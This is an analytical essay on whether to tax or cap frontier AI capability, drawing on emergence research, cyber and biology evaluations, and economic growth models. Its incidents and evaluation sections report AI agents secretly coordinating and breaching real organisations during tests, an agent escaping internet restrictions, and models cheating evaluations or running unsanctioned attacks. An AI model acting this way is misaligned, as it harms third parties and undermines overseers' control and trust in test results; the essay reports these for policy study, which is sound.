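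The evidence for a collapse is thin. Park and colleagues matched the model's forgetting rate to one observed decline in each of four fields, such as the 21 percent relative drop in the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths in colonoscopies after twelve weeks of AI assistance, but a single adjustable rate can always match a single figure. They also fitted school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption to represent delegation. Those scores changed gradually and never came near a collapse, so a good fit to them can't confirm that one exists. In addition, the sharp fall near 0.85 comes from random variation among the simulated agents. In the equations without that variation, the state in which people keep their full capability becomes unstable only when K reaches 1.

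Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, locates the tipping point in how intensively people use AI. The model follows a stock of adaptive capacity z, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which people maintain by exploring and experimenting for themselves. In its simplest version

dz/dt = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z,

where s is the amount of exploration, η is how quickly exploration builds capacity and ρ is how quickly capacity decays without it. With Battu's illustrative values of η = 4 and ρ = 1, growth balances decay when z(1 − z) = (1 − s)/(4s). The left side can never exceed one quarter, so if s falls below one half, no positive level of capacity can last.

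Battu assumes that exploration falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 at maximum AI assistance. Capacity then settles at 0.95 without AI and at 0.71 when assistance is at half its maximum. At about 58 percent of the maximum, the stable level has fallen to 0.5, and any further increase in assistance sends capacity towards zero. If assistance is then cut back to half its maximum, capacity recovers only if it is still above 0.29. If people stop using AI altogether, it recovers from anything above 0.05, so with these values the trap is hard to escape mainly for people who keep relying on AI.

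The cliff depends on the assumption that capacity is harder to rebuild when little of it remains, which the growth term represents by squaring z. Replacing z² with z would make capacity decline smoothly to zero, with no jump. The model also assumes that AI replaces exploration. If AI encourages exploration instead, for example by suggesting competing hypotheses for people to test, more assistance raises adaptive capacity.

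Both results come from simulations, and neither measures a tipping point in a real society. Battu's threshold also concerns AI use, and frontier capability affects it only through how much exploration people give up when better systems arrive. If medicine, law and engineering crossed that threshold at different capability levels, total losses would rise gradually even if losses within each profession rose abruptly. The abrupt losses would occur closer together if the professions depended on one another's expertise.

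## What tests and incidents show about jumps

Some abilities of language models have appeared suddenly as the models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They compared models' test scores with the amount of computing power used to train them. On some tasks, scores stayed close to random guessing until the models reached a certain scale, then rose far above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

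If dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, expected damage could jump with little warning. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how many jumps in ability are real, and the answer may differ between test scores and harm.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. An exact-match score gives no credit for a long sum with one wrong digit, so a model can get better at every digit long before its score rises. They replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Shah and colleagues add that most of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, came from multiple-choice or exact-match scoring.

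*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Let a model's underlying skill z grow with its scale s according to

z = a log s + b

and let the model pass a test whenever z exceeds a fixed pass mark. The result jumps from fail to pass at that mark, although z itself never jumps. If performance varies from one attempt to the next, the jump becomes a ramp, and the amount of variation determines its steepness. Suppose z rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in scale and varies normally around that level. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the pass rate climbs from 10 to 90 percent while scale grows by a factor of 1.8. With a standard deviation of 1, the same climb takes more than a 350-fold increase.

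Averages can also hide progress. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. Suppose hard questions improve from 20 to 30 percent while easy ones slip from 60 to 50. The average stays at 40, and it rises sharply only when both groups improve. Wu and Lo could predict where the jump would come by tracking the two groups separately.

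Some sharp transitions still appear when the measure is changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes part of the record of jumps to scoring, but also cites sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. The 2025 study of small models found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. This is fairly weak evidence about dangerous abilities. The models were small, and a transition partway through a training run matters to a regulator only if it falls between two versions that somebody tests or releases.

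The definition of emergence also depends on which models researchers compare. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world with only large models, where nobody would know that smaller ones fail. The original studies measured scale by training, but *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, extends the idea to reasoning models, which also improve through reinforcement learning and by searching for answers while they work.

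### Why smooth skill can still do sudden harm

Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that scores on an all-or-nothing test can jump suddenly even when the underlying skill grows smoothly. But harm may follow the scores rather than the skill. If an attack on a power grid needs every step to work, an attacker who gets most of them right may do no damage. In that case, the all-or-nothing score is a better guide to damage than a smooth measure of skill.

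Shah and colleagues doubt that large jumps are likely, but they concede that people often ultimately care about the nonlinear measure, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict it from the linear one. They also suspect some hindsight bias, because researchers often identify the smooth measure only after seeing a jump.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues more generally that gaps in capability between countries can grow on one measure and shrink on a similar one. It concludes that the right measure depends on how utility changes as measured capability rises. The same holds for damage. If harm from fraud is proportional to the number of victims, the average success rate of a scam is a good measure. For an attack that is worthless unless finished, the completion rate is better. Many attacks fall in between, since an intruder who never reaches the main target may still steal something on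 the way.

A regulator can still use smooth measures of the underlying skill to anticipate a jump in damage, provided it knows the skill level at which the harm starts. This is close to the case of a known threshold, where the best policy is a cap just below it. If the regulator doesn't know that level, it can infer little from steady progress in the skill about when the harm will start.

### Google DeepMind's case for continuity

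In April 2025 Shah and colleagues argued in detail for "approximate continuity", their assumption that general AI capability won't jump while computing power, research effort and data grow gradually. They do not claim that capability will grow gradually over time. They accept surprises that are rare and confined to a narrow ability, as long as no model goes from complete inability to reliable success at a task in one jump. They argue that a narrow gain would probably leave other abilities as bottlenecks.

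The first of their four claims comes from the history of technology. When thousands of people work on improving something, progress comes from many separate lines of research. A breakthrough in one line adds only a little to overall progress if the lines can replace one another, and the slowest lines limit its effect if each needs the others. Grace and colleagues searched for exceptions and found several in which a measure jumped more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. Given how hard they had searched, they still considered such a jump in AI fairly unlikely. That is reasonable, although even a small probability may worry a regulator if the loss is enormous.

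Shah and colleagues claim that scores on broad benchmarks rarely jump. One team predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the predicted model's computing power. Another found that a single factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly over a 100,000-fold range of computing power. But a third extrapolated broad scores through a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by up to 20 percentage points. The scores of a harmless model and a harmful one could easily differ by less than that.

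The third claim is that even single tasks rarely show dramatic jumps. Most reported gains were below 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few tasks on which a model went from chance to more than 90 percent, such as a set of mathematical word problems for GPT-3 and a test called Hindsight Neglect for GPT-4. Both jumps followed an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more. When models are that far apart, a smooth curve can look like a sudden jump, and later work predicted several supposedly emergent abilities by using more models.

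Finally, they are unconvinced by specific proposals for how future jumps might happen. They think the best one is that a certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. For example, asking a model to reason step by step helps only above a certain scale. But the technique's average performance improves smoothly, and that scale is just the point where it overtakes direct answers. Other technologies also have thresholds, yet their progress rarely jumps.

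They allow for exceptions, such as a new paradigm that could replace current methods or a new training technique that could follow its own, better curve. Users might also find a way to get much more out of a model already in wide use, which would give many people abilities that no developer had tested for safety. They do not count AI that automates research as an exception, because research effort is one of the inputs and would also accelerate.

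This argument is strong for broad capability but leaves two gaps in estimating the slope of marginal damage. Some harms depend on narrow abilities, which Shah and colleagues agree can jump, and a regulator may control only one of the inputs. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that since the start of the year the best score had risen from about 5 to 25 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, and from about 10 to 25 percent on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Larger training runs explained little of either gain, so a limit on their size would have allowed much of this progress. Shah and colleagues can attribute the progress to research effort, but nobody measures that input well, so it is hard to say what observation would contradict them.

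Broad measures of AI capability have mostly shown steady growth through 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored the OpenAI model at 167 on Epoch's Capabilities Index in September, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch had measured since September 2024. METR's task horizon has also grown steadily. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Steady growth at that rate still leaves large steps between models, because the horizon grows 2.7-fold if a developer waits six months between releases. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so its current tasks would not reliably show a jump beyond that length.

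### Cyberattacks on simulated networks

In cyberattack tests, the rate of completed attacks can jump even when average progress rises gradually. The 32-step attack mentioned earlier takes place on a simulated corporate network that AISI calls The Last Ones, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. The completion rate therefore rose from zero to 30 percent with an average gain of only six steps.

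A later checkpoint, a further-trained version of the same model, finished 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, an industrial network that the earlier version had never solved. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the gain on The Last Ones. If both versions were equally good, the later one would do at least this much better almost a fifth of the time. Still, a rule that applied only when a company released a new model could miss improvements of this kind.

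OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished 3 of 10 attempts, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains are not limited to one family of models. Progress also depends on how much computing power a model uses during the attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount of progress, without levelling off.

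Progress on shorter cyber tasks has sped up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth in a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts their gains among the largest jumps since its testing began. But AISI's test suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so AISI couldn't tell how far above the trend they were or whether a faster trend had begun.

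### A network nobody expected to fall

The most abrupt result so far came in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6 Astra's results imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate above 76 percent. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation.

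On this one task, OpenAI's models went from complete failure to reliable success in a single step, which Shah and colleagues said should not happen. The cost of a solution then fell. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs with the older model and 59 with the newer one. Although both models score 100 percent, an attacker with many targets could therefore do more than twice as much damage with the newer one on the same budget.

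Results from other tests of the same two generations look much less abrupt. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* presents the security company Irregular's work with OpenAI. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, grouped by predicted difficulty, and its CyScenarioBench tests longer operations.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
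| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 15% | 38% |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks, short tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection, short tasks | 51% | 52% |

The table shows why no single test can give the slope of the damage curve. The same advance took one network from safe to defeated, had no effect on the Elite targets, and raised success across all of FrontierCyber by 23 percentage points. This resembles the earlier example of fifty routes to harm with scattered thresholds. The grouping by difficulty is only approximate, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

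Real networks also differ from Zero Energy. The simulation had automatic protection but no human defenders, and AISI had to switch off one important Windows security feature. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards. Irregular's finding that the ability to avoid detection barely changed suggests that a network with an alert security team might have resisted the models better.

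Other differences between the test and real networks may make the test understate the danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI calls its findings a lower bound, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Estimates of that share and how fast it grows with each model would be more useful for measuring marginal damage than another pass-or-fail test, but nobody has published either.

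Most attackers get access to a jump in frontier capability only after a delay. AISI found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The damage that follows will depend on how many weak systems defenders have fixed by then.

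### Biology and the problem of small numbers

The evidence on biology is thinner and seems to show less of a jump. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before. Knowledge tests can't show whether a novice with a chatbot could carry out a dangerous project from start to finish.

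Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together stood in for part of a sensitive virology project. Some participants could use AI models, and the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group.

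These percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to about 6 in favour of AI. If AI had really doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have detected it less than a third of the time. Pooling the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced success or greatly increased it.

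The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices reliably successful, but weak evidence about the slope. As the earlier calculation showed, when a project needs several hard steps, help with each one may hardly change the completion rate at first. One would therefore expect a flat result whether the technology will never help much or is still below a steep section of the curve. Trials with successive models could distinguish these cases, but no published trial appears to have tested novices with the models of 2026.

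Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models in 2025 with extra safeguards against biological risks because they could not rule out the danger. Those decisions reflect the companies' uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

### How the test itself moves the threshold

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, for example by presenting the puzzle, recording earlier moves and carrying out the model's choices. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported the lower score from its standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The higher score came from a harness with features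 OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

If a law capped capability at a score of 90 percent, Astra would be well below the limit with one harness and above it with the other. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, because users and attackers can build better harnesses too. A better harness can also cause a real jump in capability. Here it added 37 percentage points without further training, so a limit on training would not have prevented the gain. Shah and colleagues' exception for new ways of using existing models covers this case.

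A single test can also make progress look faster than it is. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 percent when the test appeared in March 2026 to about 30 percent in July, and reached 62.7 percent half a year after the test appeared. Epoch's broader index rose at roughly its usual pace over the same period. Scores on a new test have a lot of room to improve at first, and developers have good reason to work on raising them.

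Cyber tests have the same problem. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task when it measures time horizons. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Familiar material also affects scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score on one cyber benchmark fell from 100 to 39 percent once the test no longer included historical vulnerabilities. Astra was still far from a threshold on the new version that it had seemed to pass on the old one.

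All this makes a regulator less certain where a damage threshold lies on any measurable scale, so expected damage rises more gradually, as with Pizer's smeared kink. Testing with several harnesses and budgets would reduce the uncertainty, but not much of the part that comes from differences between the test and the outside world. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that evaluation in synthetic environments gives a limited understanding of real-world use.

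### The incidents of 2026

Incidents outside the test environment give more direct evidence of harm. In the best known, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

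On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, OpenAI also revealed that its agents had probed US government websites, and that an agent in a training run had got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. In its incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing, AISI called what the agent did "possible, sustained, and new".

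People have also used AI in attacks. The Jakarta Post lists AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that an AI-powered attack left some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services unavailable for days.

These cases suggest that realised harm is rising, but a dozen or so incidents, spread across different models and settings, are too few to show the shape of the damage curve. They involve real organisations and some of the models most capable at cyber tasks. The damage so far has been limited, which fits a curve that starts low and climbs gradually. The number of incidents also depends on more than capability. Companies now run more agents for longer, and several of these breaches happened because someone had told a model to attack something and then set up the test badly. Disclosure dates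 are misleading too, since Anthropic's first cases came to light more than three months after the earliest one happened.

### Willingness and ability

How often a model tries something it shouldn't is a separate question from how often it succeeds. AISI counted forbidden shortcuts in five models' cyber tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, an older and less capable model. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods matter a great deal.

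A constant rate of forbidden attempts is only partly reassuring, because marginal damage can still rise steeply if more of the attempts succeed. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 12 percent of its runs, whatever its capability. If 1 percent of those attempts succeed, about one run in 800 causes harm, but if better models succeed 90 percent of the time, about one run in nine does. In one of AISI's cases, a model tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems from outside, and AISI said the attempt might have worked against weaker security.

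How often models attempt attacks may also change. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives rates of 29.2 percent for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. If attempt rates and ability rise together, their product rises faster than either. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and better training could bring the rate back down.

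### Why small incidents cannot rule out a jump

Suppose small incidents cause damage of 1, 2, 4 and 8 over four generations of models. One forecaster expects the doubling to continue, with damage of 16 in the next generation. Another expects the same doubling plus a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that causes damage of 1,000, which brings expected damage to 116. Both forecasts fit the first four generations perfectly, so the record gives no reason to prefer either one, but they imply very different slopes for marginal damage.

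A record without catastrophes sets only a loose limit on the risk, even if the risk never changes. After ten generations of models without a catastrophe, a constant risk of 26 percent per generation is compatible with the record at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the danger starts only above some level of capability, a safe record shows at most that the most capable models haven't reached that level. If harm takes time to appear, they may have reached it already.

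Small incidents are more informative when they share a cause with large ones. If one breach in 200 turned into a disaster, a rise from 10 to 40 breaches a year would raise the expected number of disasters from 0.05 to 0.2 a year. Investigators could then estimate the danger long before a disaster happened. But the ratio may not stay at one in 200. If agents became able to use what they found in a breach to reach a power company, each breach would be more dangerous, and a count of breaches would not show the change. Records of how far each intrusion got, what it could have reached and how long people took to stop it would be more useful than a count for estimating how steeply damage rises.

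## The value lost by forgoing more capability

A regulator who knows the damage curve exactly still needs to know how fast the value of further capability falls to choose between a tax and a cap. The regulator cannot infer this rate from the total value of AI. Suppose existing systems are worth 1,000 a year in one country and 10,000 in another, but in both the next unit of capability is worth 20 and the one after it 18. Forbidding the next unit loses 20 in either country, and marginal value falls by 2 per unit in both. A cap at the current frontier would leave existing uses in place, so what AI already does for doctors or programmers is weak evidence about how much value the cap would lose.

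### Why a flat value line makes a tax unreliable

If a regulator setting a tax misjudges marginal value, capability misses its target by the error divided by b, the rate at which marginal value falls. An error of 2 puts capability 1 unit off target if b is 2, and 10 units off if b is 0.2. The table applies Weitzman's formula to the gentle damage curve from the first worked example, where marginal damage rises by 0.5 per unit.

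| Slope of marginal value (b) | Shift in capability from an error of 2 | Advantage of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 10 | −15.00 |

The same damage curve that favours a tax when b is 2 strongly favours a cap when b is 0.2. The size of the cap's advantage is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that both lines stay straight over 20 units.

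When marginal value falls very steeply, the choice of instrument hardly matters, because either one leads to nearly the same level of capability. Weitzman gives the example of producers near a fixed capacity. A shortage of chips or electricity could put AI developers in that position for a year or two, until new factories and power stations made marginal value fall less steeply again.

He also considers producers with only a few techniques to choose from. A developer might have two practical options, improving its current model or training one ten times as large. Its choice would then be the same across a wide range of tax rates, but a small cut near the rate at which it switches would lead it to train the larger model.

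### Uncertainty that developers share

The tax's advantage over a cap, positive or negative, is proportional to s², the variance of the regulator's error about marginal value. But the formula counts only information that developers have in time to act on it. If nobody knows what a new capability will be worth, developers under a tax can't adjust to its value, so they build as much as they would under a cap.

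Much of the uncertainty about AI seems to be of this shared kind. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable systems would do to the economy, and less because they expect different rates of progress. Developers have better information about their own orders and research, but probably not about how highly capable systems would affect the economy. If developers could foresee only a quarter of the variance, the tax's advantage on the gentle curve would shrink from 0.75 to 0.19, and the cap's advantage on the steep curve from 3 to 0.75.

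### When a lead is worth more to a company than to society

The analysis so far assumes that developers can charge exactly what capability is worth to society. In practice, they also profit by taking customers from one another. Suppose making a model one unit more capable earns its developer 30, of which 10 comes from customers who leave a rival's nearly equal product. Society gains only 20. If marginal damage at that level of capability is also 20, a tax of 20 per unit would let developers go too far, and the regulator would have to charge 30 to stop them there.

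Developers can also earn less than their work is worth, because customers rarely pay the full value of what they buy and competitors copy good ideas. This has little effect on the comparison. If developers capture half the value at every level, their value line is half as high and half as steep, and surprises are half as large. A tax half as large then produces the same behaviour as before.

A real problem arises when the private line has a different slope from the social one. Let private marginal value fall at rate b′ while social marginal value still falls at rate b. Developers then move by e/b′ when value turns out to be e higher than expected, and

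advantage of the tax = s²/b′ − s²(b + d)/(2b′²).

The tax's advantage over the cap is positive only if the private slope b′ is greater than (b + d)/2, the average of the two social slopes. With b = 2 and d = 0.5, b′ must exceed 1.25. If b′ is 1, the tax's earlier advantage of 0.75 becomes a disadvantage of 1.

Private value can also jump for reasons unrelated to social value. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, argues that the leading developers have a financial reason to slow down before going public, because selling existing models brings in more money than training new ones. A rival's surprise launch could give them a reason to speed up. Developers respond to these private shocks in the same way as to real surprises in value. So if the two are independent and have the same variance, the private shocks turn the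 tax's lead of 0.75 into a deficit of 0.5.

### How a race flattens the private line

Suppose two developers compete, and each values its next unit of capability at

a − bq + rq′

where q is its own capability and q′ is its rival's. The number r measures how much more a further advance is worth when the rival is one unit better. If both developers face the same tax and respond in the same way, q equals q′, and the private marginal value they share is

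a − (b − r)q.

With b = 2 and no rivalry, this line falls at a rate of 2. With r = 1.8, it falls at a rate of only 0.2, so an error of 2 in the tax again shifts capability by 10 units. Each developer would respond modestly if its rival's capability stayed fixed, but when one developer advances, a further advance becomes more worthwhile for the other.

If a company cares only about its lead, r equals b, because its marginal value depends only on q − q′. Suppose a market is worth 100 and a one-unit lead raises a company's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The first unit is worth 10 to the company. After the rival catches up, the next unit is also worth 10. After ten such rounds, capability has risen by ten units and neither company's chances have changed, but both still have the same reason to continue. If the market also grows as AI improves, r exceeds b and private marginal value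 rises with capability. A fixed tax could not then hold the two developers at an intermediate level, but a cap that bound both of them could.

The size of r is hard to estimate for frontier AI. Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer at the lender Credibly, told PYMNTS that developers who pull back would lose ground to competitors who keep going, which implies a large r. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, told the same outlet that advancing only as fast as the market can absorb new capabilities makes economic sense for developers, which implies that the marginal value of further advances falls. Both are opinions given without estimates.

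Rivalry also makes it hard to interpret a company's own account of what it would lose under a cap. A company that stops alone loses both its lead and the use of the forgone capability. If every competitor stops at the same point, it loses only the use of the capability, which is much closer to the loss to society. A company could therefore sincerely oppose a limit on itself alone and support the same limit on everyone. But if competitors abroad carried on, the company would lose its lead as well, and the cap would prevent less of the damage.

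### Doing the same tasks better, or doing more tasks

The main economic reason to expect diminishing value from more capability is that production has bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an essay by Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Income per person in the United States has nonetheless kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it has since 1870.

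Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain this with a model in which the economy needs many tasks and can't easily replace one with another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can, and in their model σ is below 1. If AI makes unlimited amounts of some tasks available, those tasks account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, then

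output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between software and other inputs is 0.5, unlimited software would raise total output by only about 2 percent. The first doubling of software would add 1.0 percentage point, the second 0.5 and the third 0.26. Marginal value therefore falls quickly when AI only gets better at tasks it already does.

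When AI takes over new tasks, marginal value rises instead. The next table uses σ = 0.2. This value reproduces a figure that Conversable Economist reports from Jones: output would rise 19 percent if AI supplied all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs.

| Share of the economy that AI supplies without limit | Total gain in output | Extra gain from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
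| 10% | 3% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 19% | 0.6 points |
| 90% | 78% | 4.7 points |
| 98% | 166% | 50 points |

The historical evidence fits this distinction. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023, even if machines had improved as much as they did. The figure is rough because they identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research, a measurement they call "heroic".

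A regulator therefore needs to know whether the next unit of capability will improve AI at its current tasks or extend it to others. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once AI has taken over the last tasks where people were the bottleneck. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. On either view, a cap on capability could sacrifice little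 income for years and then a great deal.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since a chain fails if an attacker breaks any one link. A system that was superhuman at software engineering and little else might add only a few percent to output and still help someone hack the financial system. Over that range of capability, marginal damage could climb while marginal value stayed low and fairly flat, and both slopes would then favour a cap.

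Cheaper models also reduce the value of the frontier. Many tasks have a level of performance beyond which improvement is worth nothing to the customer. A company that needs a model to sort its invoices will stop paying for better ones once a cheap one makes no mistakes. The marginal value of capability therefore depends on how many tasks still require a better model, and how valuable those tasks are.

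### What further growth is worth

Extra income adds less to people's wellbeing when they already have a lot. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how strongly this affects the case for continuing with a dangerous technology. In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. Jones calls the risk figure "completely made up" and uses it to illustrate the trade-off.

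Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption of roughly $40,000. As people get richer, this multiple rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them. Society should stop using AI when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the risk. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, that happens at a multiple of 10.

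How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Set today's consumption c equal to 1. If γ is 1, utility and the multiple both equal 6 + log c. The multiple reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means that consumption has risen 55-fold. This takes 40 years, over which the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the multiple is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

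Jones's model contains both of the slopes used in Weitzman's rule, although Jones was not comparing taxes with caps. Which policy the rule favours depends on the curvature of utility, γ, even when the technology is the same. With γ = 1, every year of AI use adds the same 0.1 units of utility, so marginal value is flat. Marginal damage, which is the 1 percent risk multiplied by everything at stake, rises from 0.06 to 0.10 over the 40 years. This favours a cap. With γ = 2, the gain shrinks from 0.1 units a year at the start to 0.064 when society should stop, and it would be about 0.002 after 40 years. At the stopping point, marginal value falls ten times as fast as marginal damage rises, which favours a tax.

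However, developers earn money rather than utility. With 10 percent annual growth, each year adds more dollars than the last, and the fortieth year adds about fifty times as many as the first. If developers' profits grew in proportion, private marginal value would rise even while the gain in wellbeing shrank, and a tax would then fail despite the steep social slope.

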